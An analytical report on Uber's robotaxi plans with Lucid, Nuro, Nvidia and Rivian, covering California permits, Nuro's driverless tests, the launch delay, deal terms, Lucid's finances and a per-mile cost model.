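The DMV's overhaul left the CPUC's requirements unchanged, according to Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The CPUC separates pilot programs from deployment programs. In its Drivered Pilot, a company may carry passengers only with a safety operator in the car, and it may not charge them or put strangers in the same car (CPUC, 2022). The Driverless Pilot requires a DMV driverless testing permit.

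Only the deployment programs allow fares. To join one, a company must get a deployment permit from the DMV, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. Applicants for either driverless program must also submit a plan for protecting passengers, who will have no driver to help them if they fall ill or a stranger tries to get in.

| Permit | What it allows | Nuro's position with the Gravity |
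|---|---|---|
| DMV testing with a driver | Self-driving with a safety operator | Holds it |
| DMV driverless testing | Self-driving with an empty driver's seat | Holds it since April 2026 |
| DMV deployment | Operation outside a testing program | Holds one, probably only for delivery robots |
| CPUC Drivered Pilot | Unpaid rides with a safety operator | Holds it since May 7, 2026 |
| CPUC Driverless Pilot | Test rides without a safety operator | No permit reported |
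| CPUC driverless deployment | Paid rides without a safety operator | Still needed it in May 2026 |

The CPUC's part of this system may change. In August 2025 it opened a proceeding on several unresolved questions, including partnerships, like Uber and Nuro's, between self-driving companies and other regulated passenger carriers (CPUC, 2025). A commissioner proposed new rules in the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), dated September 4, 2026, but they need a commission vote to take effect. The existing rules were still in use in mid-August.

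### The permits Nuro holds

Uber and Lucid's contract leaves it to Uber, Nuro or both to obtain the permits for self-driving. So far Nuro has obtained them.

Nuro received its driverless testing permit in April 2026, according to its May 8 press release, though press reports often give May, when the permit became news. The DMV already allowed Nuro to test its R3 delivery robot without a driver and updated that permission to include the Gravity, according to Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads*. Since the new rules arrived only on April 28, the DMV probably judged the Gravity under the old ones, and the 50,000-mile minimum may not have applied.

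Under the permit, the Gravity may drive itself at any hour in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, at up to 45 mph, in conditions no worse than light rain or moderate fog. San Francisco is a separate county, so the driverless cars can't go there yet. The speed limit also effectively keeps them off freeways, so a trip from Sunnyvale to Palo Alto would have to use ordinary streets.

If the same rain limit applied to the public service, Uber would have to suspend driverless rides in a heavy storm, when many people want a taxi. The limit could matter soon, because January to March is the wet season in the Bay Area.

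Nuro also appears on the DMV's list of deployment permits, but the DMV would probably have to amend that permit or issue another for the robotaxi. The list doesn't name the vehicle, but the permit's speed limit of 25 to 35 mph suits a delivery robot much better than a robotaxi. Nuro's website describes its deployment permit as the first the DMV granted, and Nuro was building delivery vehicles at the time. *Nuro receives driverless testing permit ahead of Uber robotaxi service launch*, a news report from May 2026, also includes a DMV deployment permit among the approvals Nuro still needed.

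The CPUC's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* (2026) lets Nuro carry passengers until May 2029, but only in the Drivered Pilot. Nuro may not accept payment, and it needs an airport's permission to operate there. The person operating the car must hold a DMV permit for test operators. Nuro (2026) promised the CPUC in a sworn statement that a trained safety driver would supervise every passenger trip in the pilot. Neither this permit nor the one for driverless testing lets Nuro carry passengers without a safety operator in the car.

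### Employee rides and the Houston tests

Lucid kept delivering test cars after CES, but reports disagree on how many Nuro had by the spring. In April, The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi* put the number at 100. A month later, Electrek reported that Lucid had delivered 75, while Future Transport-News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service* put the fleet at nearly 100. One of these figures may have been out of date, and it isn't clear when Lucid delivered the last car. By November, the fleet had passed 100.

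Uber employees began riding in the Gravitys in early April, with safety operators at the wheel. They could request a car through the Uber app, much as a customer would. The Next Web describes the purpose as testing how the software, the car and the rider's experience work together, especially at pickup and drop-off. Those stops are hard because the rider's pin may be beside a fire hydrant or across a busy road. The car has to find a legal place to stop nearby and wait without blocking traffic, and the rider has to find the car.

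Employees are convenient but atypical test passengers. They know more than most people about how the service should work, they are more patient with its faults, and Nuro can easily ask them afterward what went wrong. They are also less likely to arrive drunk, bring a lot of luggage or change their destination mid-ride.

The rides began about a month before the CPUC issued its permit on May 7. Nuro may have considered them vehicle testing, which the DMV had already permitted, rather than a passenger service. The same question will come up when employees start riding without a safety operator. If the CPUC counts those trips as passenger service, Nuro will need a Driverless Pilot permit before they begin.

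Nuro has also been testing in Houston, where the cars still have safety operators, according to GeekRadar. Nuro's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a guide for police and firefighters in Texas, says the Gravity may use highways and drive at up to 70 mph with a safety operator. Without one, it must stay on surface streets with speed limits of 45 mph or less. Highway miles in Houston help develop the software but provide little evidence that it can safely turn left across traffic in Palo Alto with nobody at the wheel.

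The weather limits are the same as in California. If heavy rain or fog begins during a trip, the car has to stop safely and wait until conditions improve or a remote operator takes control. This could happen often in Houston, which gets a lot of sudden, heavy rain. Faisal reports that Uber expects Houston to become its second market for the Gravity later in 2027.

### What changed on November 24

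The driverless tests began in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, all in Santa Clara County. The companies plan to add more Bay Area cities in 2027. Kothari reports that the tests use more than 100 Gravitys, all with newer hardware and software than the cars in the earlier tests. The newer cars presumably benefit from what Nuro learned in a year of driving, but some of the earlier miles came from a slightly different vehicle. For each change, Nuro has to show that the earlier results are still valid or repeat the affected tests.

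These cities are a sensible place to start because they have mostly wide streets and good weather, and Nuro's headquarters are in Mountain View. They are easier to drive in than central San Francisco, so success in Los Altos won't prove that the cars are ready for it. Waymo already offers paid driverless rides in the same area, so a robotaxi can work there, but Uber will have competition.

Until November, a person in the car could brake within a second or so of noticing a problem, but now the car has to stop itself. According to GeekRadar, Nuro's software requests a rate of deceleration, and Lucid's car divides the braking between its motors and hydraulic brakes. Sensors report how much braking force is available, so the software can leave a longer gap to the car ahead when there is less than usual.

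Under Nuro's plan for Texas, a remote assistant still monitors a driverless Gravity. If the police pull it over, the car stops, disables its motors, locks its brakes and turns on its hazard lights. It drives itself again only after an officer tells Nuro's remote staff that it may. A specialist may also be able to move the car remotely if the police ask. After a crash, the car won't try to drive itself, and Nuro sends an employee and tows it.

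A remote assistant can't replace a safety operator in an emergency, so the software has to handle emergencies itself. At 45 mph a car travels 66 feet per second, and a person watching a video feed would need time to notice a child running into the road, decide what to do and send a command. Remote staff are useful mainly once the car has stopped, or when it is moving slowly and the software can't find a way around an obstacle.

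### The evidence for removing the safety operator

Before Nuro removed the safety operators from its cars, the cars had driven around the clock in the Bay Area and Houston for almost a year. Nuro had also run driverless tests on its closed course in Las Vegas, which included encounters with pedestrians and drivers who failed to yield. It had run large-scale simulations as well, according to Faisal.

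Road tests, simulation and closed-course tests each make up for a weakness in the others. On public roads, the software encounters situations that no engineer thought of, but it may drive for months without encountering the most dangerous ones. In a simulator, Nuro can have a cyclist fall in front of the car ten thousand times, at slightly different speeds and angles. On the closed course, engineers can stage some of the same events with a real car and check whether it stops where the simulated one did.

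Nuro says it tests its system in dozens of categories before approving it for driverless operation. It starts with general goals for safety and good conduct on the road, turns them into requirements, and measures the whole system against those. It also measures individual parts of the software. The method is reasonable, but outsiders can't judge the outcome without knowing how strict the requirements are and how often the cars met them.

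Reports of the November announcement give no figures for the Gravitys' autonomous miles, safety-operator takeovers, or crashes. The mileage could be large. As an illustration, a hundred cars each driving themselves 50 miles a day for 300 days would cover 1.5 million miles, though the fleet didn't have a hundred cars for the whole period.

The number of takeovers would be hard to interpret on its own, because a cautious operator may take over when the car would have been fine. Developers can replay each takeover in a simulator to see what the car would have done. Suppose operators took over 1,000 times, and in the replays the car stopped safely in 990 cases and hit something in the other ten. Those ten cases would matter far more than the total, and the public would learn about them only if Nuro published the replays.

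California requires companies to report some of this information. Before the April 2026 rules, a company testing without drivers had to report any collision involving a driverless test car within 10 days and file an annual report of disengagements (when a car leaves self-driving mode), according to Paso Robles Daily News' *DMV authorizes WeRide to test driverless vehicles in San Jose*. The DMV publishes the collision reports on its website. The Gravity began driving itself on public roads only in December 2025, so an annual report on its first full year of tests couldn't appear before the end of 2026.

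Those reports would help most if Nuro separated the Gravity from its other test cars, because a combined total could hide differences between models. Nuro also tests Toyota Priuses in California, and its sworn statement commits it to reporting both models to the CPUC on the same basis.

### Why the launch moved to 2027

In July 2025 the companies said they would launch in 2026, and in October they told Bloomberg that the launch would be in the Bay Area. They repeated the 2026 date at CES, and as late as June 2026 they expected to meet it. In November 2026 they postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2027. Neither Kothari nor Faisal reports an explanation from the companies.

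Nuro had its driverless testing permit in April but didn't announce driverless tests until seven months later, so permission to test wasn't the obstacle. The timing matched what a spokesperson had said in May, that the tests would begin later in the year. But starting on November 24 left 37 days of 2026 for the driverless tests, the employee rides and the remaining permits, which was too little time. The companies most likely needed longer than they had hoped to get the software or the upgraded cars ready, though they haven't confirmed this.

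A few months' delay is ordinary for a robotaxi program and better than removing the safety operator too early. In a statement that Faisal quotes, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, Samarth Kejriwal, said the companies would use the coming months to refine "our operations, infrastructure, and the in-cabin experience", but he didn't mention the driving itself.

The new date also looks tight. The first quarter ends 127 days after the November announcement. If the DMV requires another 50,000 miles of driverless testing, a hundred cars could cover that by averaging about four miles a day each, so the mileage shouldn't be a problem. Paperwork could take longer, because Nuro has to get the DMV's deployment permit for the Gravity, and a company needs that permit to join the CPUC program that allows fares.

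The CPUC's past decisions suggest that waiting times vary widely. It granted Nuro's Drivered Pilot permit 28 days after the application. On January 28, 2026, Waymo filed a request under the rules for charging fares, and it added to the request in May. The CPUC (2026) approved it on August 14, 198 days after the initial filing. If Nuro's request took as long, Nuro would have had to file by mid-September 2026 to get approval by the end of March, and filing on the day of the November announcement would mean approval in June.

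Waymo's request may have been more complicated than Nuro's will be, and Nuro may already have applied. Uber could also begin with unpaid public rides under a pilot permit, which would let it claim a launch before it could charge. But Kothari describes the plan as paid public rides, which require the deployment permits.

### Has Lucid started series production?

Lucid probably hadn't started series production of the Gravity Plus by November 24. The Next Web reported in April that Lucid expected to begin in late 2026, according to a regulatory filing. AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026) lists production of the fleet as a step still to come after the driverless tests, though it is an automated news summary and therefore a weak source. The hundred or so cars on the road belong to the test program, so they are not good evidence that production has begun.

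Nuro's test cars run on plates that the DMV issues to manufacturers, not on commercial registrations. The CPUC normally requires commercial registration for cars that carry passengers, but it exempted Nuro's Gravitys for up to twelve months, for the pilot program only. To offer paid rides, Uber and Nuro will therefore probably need to register some of the test cars commercially, which may not be possible for prototypes, or use new cars from Lucid's assembly line.

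A small service wouldn't need many cars, so Lucid could start production as late as January and still deliver enough for an opening in March. Each car would then need Nuro's software, and Nuro would have to check that sensors installed on the production line perform like those its staff fitted to the prototypes.

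## The Uber–Nvidia plan for 100,000 vehicles

On October 28, 2025, a little over three months after the Lucid deal, Uber and Nvidia announced a plan for a much larger fleet. Nvidia said it could help Uber grow its global autonomous fleet to 100,000 vehicles "over time, starting in 2027", as GamesBeat's *Robotaxis go mainstream* reported. The companies set no date for reaching 100,000. They also announced no vehicle order and named no buyer.

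### Who promised what

Nvidia supplies the technology through Hyperion 10, a reference design that gives carmakers a tested combination of computers and sensors to build into their own vehicles. It has two of Nvidia's Thor computers, 14 cameras, nine radars, one lidar and 12 ultrasonic sensors for detecting objects close to the car. Nvidia is also writing Level 4 driving software for it, but carmakers can use another developer's software instead.

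A common design could save developers a lot of repeated work, such as the new recordings Nuro had to make for the Gravity. If several carmakers mounted the same sensors in roughly the same places, recordings from one car would be much more useful for the others. But Nvidia lets carmakers customize the design, and each change reduces that benefit.

Uber supplies the riders and helps with the data. In January 2025 it agreed to offer Nvidia some of its driving data, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Eyes 100,000 Nvidia-Based Robotaxis Starting in 2027* (2025). In October the companies added a joint "data factory" to select and process such data with Nvidia's Cosmos, a set of AI models that simulate the physical world. Selection matters because most driving is uneventful, and the software may learn more from ten seconds of a mattress sliding off a truck than from a hundred hours on an empty freeway.

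Carmakers are supposed to build the vehicles. Stellantis, the owner of Jeep and Peugeot, was the furthest along in October. It was developing vehicles for Level 4 and working with the electronics manufacturer Foxconn on the hardware. A week later, on Uber's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Khosrowshahi spoke of an "initial 5,000 vehicles" from Stellantis with Nvidia's technology, which is 5% of the target. He didn't say who would pay for them.

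The companies described the network as "Level 4-ready". According to GamesBeat, a Level 4-ready car has the equipment to drive itself but still needs approval or more testing before anyone turns that ability on. Such a car could therefore still have a person driving it.

### When, and who would own them

Some reports treated 2027 as the deadline for the 100,000 vehicles. S&P Global (2026) wrote that Uber intends to reach that number "by 2027", which would leave almost no time to build them. Bloomberg more carefully called 100,000 an eventual goal. Transport Topics' *Uber to Deploy 100,000 Nvidia-Powered Robotaxis* describes Uber as "expanding a fleet of 100,000" from 2027, which wrongly implies that the fleet already exists.

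Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice president, came closest to giving a deadline at a press briefing. In GamesBeat's garbled transcription, Briski said the companies would deploy more than 100,000 robotaxis "in the next three few years". If Briski meant three years, the fleet would be complete by late 2028, but "few" is just as likely. The written announcement gives the timing only as "over time".

On the November 2025 call, a JPMorgan analyst asked about the fleet's timeline and ownership. Khosrowshahi gave no date. He said Uber could use its own money early on to show that the fleets can earn a return, and that investors would later own them, much as property funds own hotels. He also imagined a future, perhaps ten years away, in which people add their own Level 4-ready cars to Uber's network. Under either arrangement, Uber might never buy most of the 100,000 vehicles.

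### Progress since the announcement

In March 2026, Uber and Nvidia named the first cities, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Their joint release, *NVIDIA to Launch L4 Software-Driven Robotaxis on Uber Across 28 Cities*, describes a fleet that runs entirely on Nvidia's software, starting in those two cities in the first half of 2027 and reaching 28 cities by 2028. The companies did not say how many vehicles the fleet would have.

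The fleet will use Alpamayo, an AI model that reasons step by step about unusual situations, such as a confusing construction zone. In each city, the companies will first run cars that only collect data, then offer rides with a safety operator in the car, and finally offer rides without one. The launches in early 2027 will therefore probably have safety operators.

That schedule is very ambitious. If "by 2028" means the end of that year and the first two cities open in mid-2027, the companies will have about 18 months to add the other 26, or one every three weeks. They plan to be driverless in all 28. Nuro needed almost a year to go from supervised to driverless tests of the Gravity in one region, and it still isn't carrying the public.

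In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced that Uber and Autobrains, a developer of driving software, would start a robotaxi program in Munich later that year. The cars would use Nvidia's Hyperion hardware and Autobrains' software. The companies had not yet named the carmaker. Nvidia also warned in the release that it offers many of its products on a "when-and-if-available basis" and that its statements about them are not commitments.

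By early August, Nvidia had released Alpamayo as an open-weight model, which other developers can download and adapt. On Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Khosrowshahi repeated the plan for Los Angeles and San Francisco but said only "2027", not "the first half" of 2027. This may have been shorthand rather than a delay. None of the launches he listed for the rest of 2026 used Nvidia's driving software.

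As of December 2026, the plan has cities, software and a first carmaker, but Uber and Nvidia haven't announced a purchase in any of these statements. The plan's first deadline isn't until June 2027.

Nvidia is free to work with Uber's competitors. In October 2026, the European ride-hailing company Bolt chose Nvidia's Alpamayo software to drive at least 25,000 Lucid robotaxis in Europe, beginning with data collection in Madrid in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*). These cars are separate from the 25,000 midsize cars that Uber agreed to buy from Lucid.

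The Bolt program also indicates that the exclusivity promise Lucid redacted in its contract with Uber is not a permanent, worldwide ban on working with any of Uber's competitors. The promise may still cover the United States or particular rivals, or it may expire before Bolt's cars arrive.

### Whether the Lucid cars count

Uber and Nvidia do not specify whether the Lucid robotaxis count toward the 100,000 vehicles. The Gravity has an Nvidia computer, but Nuro's software drives it, so the answer depends on how the plan defines a qualifying vehicle.

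The October wording is broad enough to include the Lucid–Nuro robotaxi. The companies referred to Uber's "global autonomous fleet" and said Nvidia and Uber's other partners would develop the vehicles using Nvidia Drive, the product family that includes the Thor computer. They also listed Nuro among the software developers that both companies support. The Munich program also suggests a broad reading, because Nvidia presents it as part of its work with Uber even though Autobrains supplies the software.

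The fleet described in March 2026 runs only on Nvidia's software, which excludes the Gravity. The companies didn't say whether that fleet makes up all or only part of the 100,000 vehicles.

The October announcement names Lucid because the company plans to use Nvidia's software in its future passenger cars. That project is separate from the robotaxi, so the mention doesn't settle the matter.

If all 20,000 Gravitys from the original guarantee count toward the 100,000, the plan adds only 80,000 vehicles to those Uber had arranged before it announced the target.

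### Rivian: a firmer deal with a softer headline

Uber signed its next purchase agreement in March 2026 with Rivian, a carmaker that relies on neither Nuro nor Nvidia for self-driving technology. Mathews (2026) reported in *Uber will operate its own robotaxis again* that Rivian is developing its own Level 4 system for its R2 SUV, with two chips of its own design, 11 cameras, five radars and one lidar. When the companies signed, Rivian had not finished the system or started making the R2.

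Uber or its fleet partners are expected to buy 10,000 Rivian cars, with an option on up to 40,000 more in 2030, according to *Uber is betting $1.25 billion on Rivian to build a fleet* (Chapman, 2026). The service should start in San Francisco and Miami in 2028 and reach 25 cities in the United States, Canada and Europe by 2031. The Next Web's *Uber and Rivian strike $1.25bn robotaxi deal* describes the extra 40,000 as an option to negotiate, so 50,000 is the maximum.

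Rivian's March 2026 filing describes a binding commitment by Uber to buy a minimum number of vehicles within set periods, but its summary doesn't give the number. The 10,000 may be that minimum. According to the filing, procedures in the contracts determine volumes and prices, so Uber may still have some flexibility.

Uber's terms with Rivian look better for Uber than those with Lucid. From what is public, Uber has to buy Lucid's cars even if Nuro's software isn't ready. Mathews reports that Uber will buy Rivian's cars if Rivian meets development and validation milestones, so Rivian carries more of the risk that the car can't drive itself.

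Uber invested the first $300 million in Lucid within two months of signing. Rivian also gets $300 million first, but up to $950 million more depends on four further milestones, some of which require proof that the driving system works. Uber will pay the average share price over the thirty trading days before each milestone, so it will get more shares for its money if Rivian's stock falls before then.

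Rivian makes both the car and the software, so Uber also avoids some of the arguments over fault that could arise between Lucid and Nuro. But if Rivian's software disappoints, Uber probably can't replace it with another company's, whereas Uber's contract with Lucid seems to allow for replacing Nuro.

Rivian also promised not to sell its Level 4 cars to Uber's direct competitors for a certain period.

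### Why the numbers don't add up to a fleet

| | Lucid | Rivian | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline number | 35,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| What Uber must buy | At least 35,000, if Lucid meets the conditions | An undisclosed minimum; 10,000 expected | Nothing announced |
| What remains open | Which Lucid model makes up part of the total | Up to 40,000 more, to negotiate | All 100,000 |
| Time limit for buying | Six years from each model's start of production | Undisclosed | None |
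| Uber's investment in the supplier | $500 million | $300 million, and up to $950 million more | None announced |
| Driving software | Nuro's | Rivian's | Nvidia's, possibly others' |

The headline numbers for Lucid, Rivian and Nvidia add up to 185,000 vehicles, but this total means very little because the Lucid number is a minimum, the Rivian number is a maximum and the Nvidia number is a goal. Some Lucid cars may also be counted twice. If Rivian's minimum is 10,000, Uber has conditionally committed to about 45,000 vehicles from Lucid and Rivian, less than a quarter of that total.

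Uber's own count is also well below 185,000. In Uber's August *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), Khosrowshahi wrote that partners had "committed approximately 120,000 vehicles" to Uber's network over the coming years. Uber didn't break this number down. If it included the full Nvidia target of 100,000 with no overlap, it would leave only 20,000 other vehicles, fewer than Lucid's 35,000 alone. So either Uber left out much of the Nvidia target or it counts some cars toward both that target and other deals.

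The 120,000 figure is also not a purchase commitment by Uber. Partners such as Waymo own their cars and make them available on the app. Uber's finance chief made this less clear on the August call by referring to "120,000 vehicle commitments that we are looking to deliver" in an answer about how Uber spends its own money.

TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026) added to the confusion by combining three unrelated figures in its headline. Uber hoped to have robotaxis in 15 cities by the end of 2026, when only a small part of the 120,000 could exist. The $10 billion covers infrastructure and stakes in other companies as well as vehicles. Divided among 120,000 cars, it would come to about $83,000 each, roughly the price of an ordinary Gravity, leaving nothing for the other spending.

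Khosrowshahi's comments on that call give a fair indication of how firm each plan is. He said Lucid had "a big order with kind of guaranteed volume", while for Nvidia he gave cities and years.

### Why Uber wants so many suppliers

Uber has partners besides Lucid, Rivian and Nvidia. Mathews found that Tesla was the only major robotaxi company that didn't work with Uber, though Uber had tried to work with it. The table lists some of Uber's other partners, based on its August 2026 call, its press releases and S&P Global.

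| Driving system | Where | Position by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Austin and Atlanta | Carrying passengers |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Carrying passengers |
| Zoox | Las Vegas, Los Angeles | Las Vegas planned for 2026, Los Angeles by mid-2027 |
| Wayve | London, Tokyo | Licensed in London with a safety driver; Tokyo pilot planned for late 2026 |
| Baidu | London | Planned for 2026 |
| Pony.ai, with Verne | Zagreb | Planned for 2026 |
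| Volkswagen | Los Angeles | Planned for 2026 |

In most of these arrangements, the supplier owns and runs the cars, and Uber finds the riders. Under the Lucid and Rivian deals, however, Uber or its fleet operators will own the cars. Mathews calls this a change of direction for a company that long insisted it was only a marketplace.

Uber justifies working with several robotaxi developers by comparing robotaxis to AI models. A few years ago, many people expected a single model to win, but several companies now compete, with different strengths. In its August remarks, Uber predicts that different robotaxi systems will likewise do best in different cities and vehicles. If that happens, a company that connects riders to all of them will be in a strong position.

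Switching robotaxi suppliers is harder than switching AI models, which a software company can do in an afternoon. A robotaxi needs depots, spare parts, trained mechanics and permits, and many of these differ between suppliers. Uber partly acknowledges this, noting that companies have to launch robotaxis city by city. It believes the difficulty makes its own services more valuable, which may be true, but running eight kinds of car will still cost more than running two.

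Uber's better reason for the plan is to depend less on Waymo. Uber's app is the only way to book a Waymo in Austin and Atlanta, but Waymo reportedly plans to end that arrangement in January 2028. When an analyst asked about the relationship in August 2026, Khosrowshahi called Waymo a very important partner. He expected to keep operating with it in both cities in 2027 but didn't mention 2028. He also said Uber didn't want to depend on one partner.

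Uber could lose business in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where it grew more than twice as fast as in the rest of the country in the third quarter of 2025. Khosrowshahi said that November that it was too early to tell whether robotaxis had caused the faster growth. Waymo might keep some cars on Uber's app after 2028 to find riders for them at quiet times, but Uber can't count on that. Zoox will also keep its own app.

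The other suppliers may not be ready in time. Rivian is to start in San Francisco and Miami in 2028. Nvidia's 28 cities could include Austin and Atlanta, but the companies have named only the two in California. Lucid's cars have an advantage because Uber or its fleet operators can send them anywhere that Nuro's software can drive and local rules allow.

Uber has some room to be patient because robotaxis are still a tiny part of its business. Khosrowshahi put them at less than 0.5% of its roughly 300 million weekly trips, including deliveries. On the August 2026 call, he also said that a robotaxi's daily trips on the app often number in the mid-20s to low 30s. At 25 trips a day each, 100,000 robotaxis would make 17.5 million trips a week, or about 6% of Uber's current total.

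## Whether the deal pays for each company

Lucid earns money from the robotaxi deal when it sells a car, but the buyer has to recover the price from fares. If too few people take the rides, Uber and its fleet operators bear most of the loss. The business case is therefore simplest for Lucid, although it is also the company in the most financial trouble.

### Lucid: more cars through a half-empty factory

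Uber's order of 20,000 cars over six years averages about 3,300 a year. Lucid delivered 15,841 cars in 2025, according to Arab News' *PIF-backed EV maker Lucid hits 16k 2025 deliveries* (2026), so the order would add roughly a fifth to that number. Uber may replace up to half of the Gravitys with Lucid's midsize robotaxi, which could reduce its Gravity purchases to about 1,700 a year. Lucid would sell the midsize cars later and at a lower price.

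The extra cars would help Lucid spread its factory costs. If the costs that don't change with output, such as buildings and machinery, were $500 million a year (an illustrative figure), they would come to about $28,000 for each of the 17,840 cars Lucid built in 2025. Another 3,333 cars would lower that to about $23,600 per car.

Lucid's results suggest the effect is real. MarketBeat's *Lucid Group Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* reports that manufacturing cost per car fell about 27% in 2025, while output nearly doubled. Some of the cost drop probably came from other improvements, such as less scrap. Taoufiq Boussaid, then Lucid's finance chief, said the Uber agreement would also help Lucid plan production.

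But a lower average cost doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. If Lucid sold the robotaxis for what the extra parts and labor cost, its average cost per car would fall but its loss would stay the same. Lucid gains only from the margin above those costs. At a margin of $10,000 per car, also an assumption, 3,333 cars a year would reduce its annual loss by about $33 million. Lucid's operating loss in the fourth quarter of 2025 alone was $1.065 billion.

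Outsiders can't calculate Lucid's margin because the company blacked out the pricing method in Article 8 and all of Exhibit D. The readable text shows only that the price comes from a formula. The self-driving hardware counts as part of the car, so the price probably includes it. Another clause covers new tariffs and changes in commodity prices after production starts, but the readable text doesn't show its effect. The clause could be valuable to Lucid if it allows a price increase. MarketBeat reports that added tariffs cost Lucid about $10,000 per car in 2025, which would come to $200 million on 20,000 cars.

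Lucid's managers also said on the February 2026 call that the Uber arrangement is a vehicle sale, with no additional licensing or subscription revenue. That limits Lucid's gain, since a robotaxi may drive several hundred thousand miles after Lucid sells it. A fee of five cents a mile over 300,000 miles would add $15,000 per car, or $300 million for the whole order, most of it profit.

On the other hand, Lucid has a weak claim to such a fee, because Nuro develops the driving system and pays to improve it. Lucid could still earn later income from spare parts, which Uber and its fleet operators may need to buy for repairs outside the warranty. Heavily used taxis need a lot of repairs. Lucid blacked out the price of those parts too.

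### Lucid's finances in 2026

Lucid planned to build 25,000 to 27,000 cars in 2026, but it cut one of the two shifts at its Arizona plant in June. Dnistran (2026) reported in *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory* that Lucid built only 2,954 cars in the third quarter and delivered 3,806. Production was 38% lower than in the second quarter, which implies that Lucid built about 7,700 cars over the two quarters. Building 25,000 cars in the year at an even pace would have required 12,500 over the same period.

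Lucid had chosen to build fewer cars so that it could sell those it already had, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026). The promised 3,333 sales a year are more valuable as a result, since they equal 28% of a year's output at the third-quarter rate. But Lucid's cash is more urgent to its survival than the promised sales, because it expected to build only a small number of robotaxis in 2026.

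Lucid's third-quarter revenue was $350.3 million, and its adjusted loss was $2.30 a share, or roughly $900 million based on the 394 million shares it had in July. At the Gravity's list price, a year of robotaxi sales would bring in about $272 million before the cost of parts.

Lucid also cut jobs in February. Bloomberg Law's *Lucid Cuts Hundreds of Workers in Latest Blow to EV Industry* (2026) puts the cut at 12% of the global workforce, while MarketBeat puts it at 12% of the US workforce, excluding hourly production staff. Lucid didn't say how many jobs it cut. It expected to save about $500 million over three years, less than it lost in the third quarter of 2026.

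Most of the money to cover these losses has come from Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 the fund agreed to raise the limit on its loan to Lucid from $750 million to about $2 billion. By August 24, 2026, Lucid had borrowed $1.7 billion and could draw about $800 million more, so the limit had evidently risen again, to about $2.5 billion. In November 2026 the fund added another $1.75 billion.

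24/7 Wall St. reports that this brought Lucid's liquidity to $3.75 billion, enough to last into the fourth quarter of 2027. About two-thirds of that was unused credit from the fund, if Lucid had borrowed nothing more since August. Uber's six-year purchase period would end in late 2032 at the earliest, so Lucid needs about five more years of funding, or much smaller losses, to be paid for the whole order. The fund has kept lending so far, but the Uber contract doesn't oblige it to continue.

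### The Bolt plan

Lucid could get more out of its robotaxi work by selling to other companies. In September 2026 it announced a plan with Bolt for at least 25,000 robotaxis built on Lucid's midsize platform. Bolt intends to own and run the cars itself, according to Browning (2026) in *Lucid and Bolt target 25,000 autonomous vehicles across Europe*. Bolt wants 100,000 self-driving vehicles of all kinds on its app by 2035.

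The companies' release, published in Spanish by Europa Press as *Lucid y Bolt se asocian para desarrollar e implementar movilidad autónoma* (2026), describes the number of cars as an objective, although Browning writes that Bolt "has agreed to deploy" them. Bolt's position is therefore closer to Uber's July 2025 statement that it "aims to deploy" cars than to the conditional purchase commitment in Uber's contract.

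If Bolt does buy 25,000 cars, Lucid could spread some of the cost of designing a midsize robotaxi over 50,000 vehicles instead of the 25,000 Uber has promised to buy. Browning reports that Bolt will set its own requirements for the vehicle and its software, and that the cars are likely to use Nvidia's Hyperion design, so Lucid probably can't reuse the robotaxi it develops for Uber unchanged. It will also have to adapt the car to European rules. Even so, Bolt's plan is better evidence of outside demand than anything Lucid had a year earlier.

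### Uber: control of the cars and the cost of idle ones

Uber wants a supply of robotaxis that Waymo can't take away, but buying the cars is expensive. Uber's drivers have long paid for their own cars, so Uber pays nothing when those cars sit idle.

However, Uber can control the supply without owning every car. Unlike Waymo, a fleet operator that owns 500 Gravitys but has no app of its own, and can use the cars only on Uber's, can't offer rides elsewhere. Uber could therefore let operators buy most of the cars and still keep much of the control.

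Uber could also afford to buy all 20,000 Gravitys. Kothari gives the list price in November 2026 as $81,750 without self-driving equipment, so they would cost about $1.6 billion. Uber's adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and some other items, was $3.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). But because adjusted EBITDA leaves out depreciation, which includes the cars' loss of value, it could make an owned fleet look more profitable than it is.

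The list price is only a rough guide. A buyer of 20,000 cars would normally expect a discount, and InsideEVs reported in November that Lucid was temporarily taking $15,000 off the Gravity for ordinary customers. The changes for robotaxi use would raise the price.

### Vehicle cost per paid mile

Whether a robotaxi pays depends heavily on how many miles it drives with a passenger. The following example uses these assumptions:

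- The Gravity costs $81,750, plus $15,000 for self-driving equipment. The second figure is the top of the range implied by Nuro's claim that its system would cost a tenth as much as others.
- The car works 330 days a year.
- Each trip covers five paid miles, and the car drives another two and a half miles empty.
- The owner scraps the car after five years or 300,000 miles, whichever comes first, and gets nothing for it.
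- The owner borrows the full price at 8% a year and repays it evenly, so interest applies on average to half the price.

The last row replaces the Gravity with Lucid's midsize car at $50,000, with the same equipment and the same lifespan.

| | 10 trips a day | 30 trips a day |
|---|---|---|
| Paid miles per year | 16,500 | 49,500 |
| Total miles per year | 24,750 | 74,250 |
| Life of the car | 5 years | About 4 years |
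| Paid miles over its life | 82,500 | 200,000 |
| Purchase cost per paid mile | $1.17 | $0.48 |
| Interest per paid mile | $0.23 | $0.08 |
| **Gravity, total per paid mile (rounded)** | **$1.41** | **$0.56** |
| **Midsize car, total per paid mile** | **$0.95** | **$0.38** |

Tripling the number of trips cuts the Gravity's cost per paid mile by 60%. The reduction would be larger if the busier car didn't wear out a year earlier. Equipment priced at $50,000 instead of $15,000 would raise the busier car's cost to about 77 cents per paid mile.

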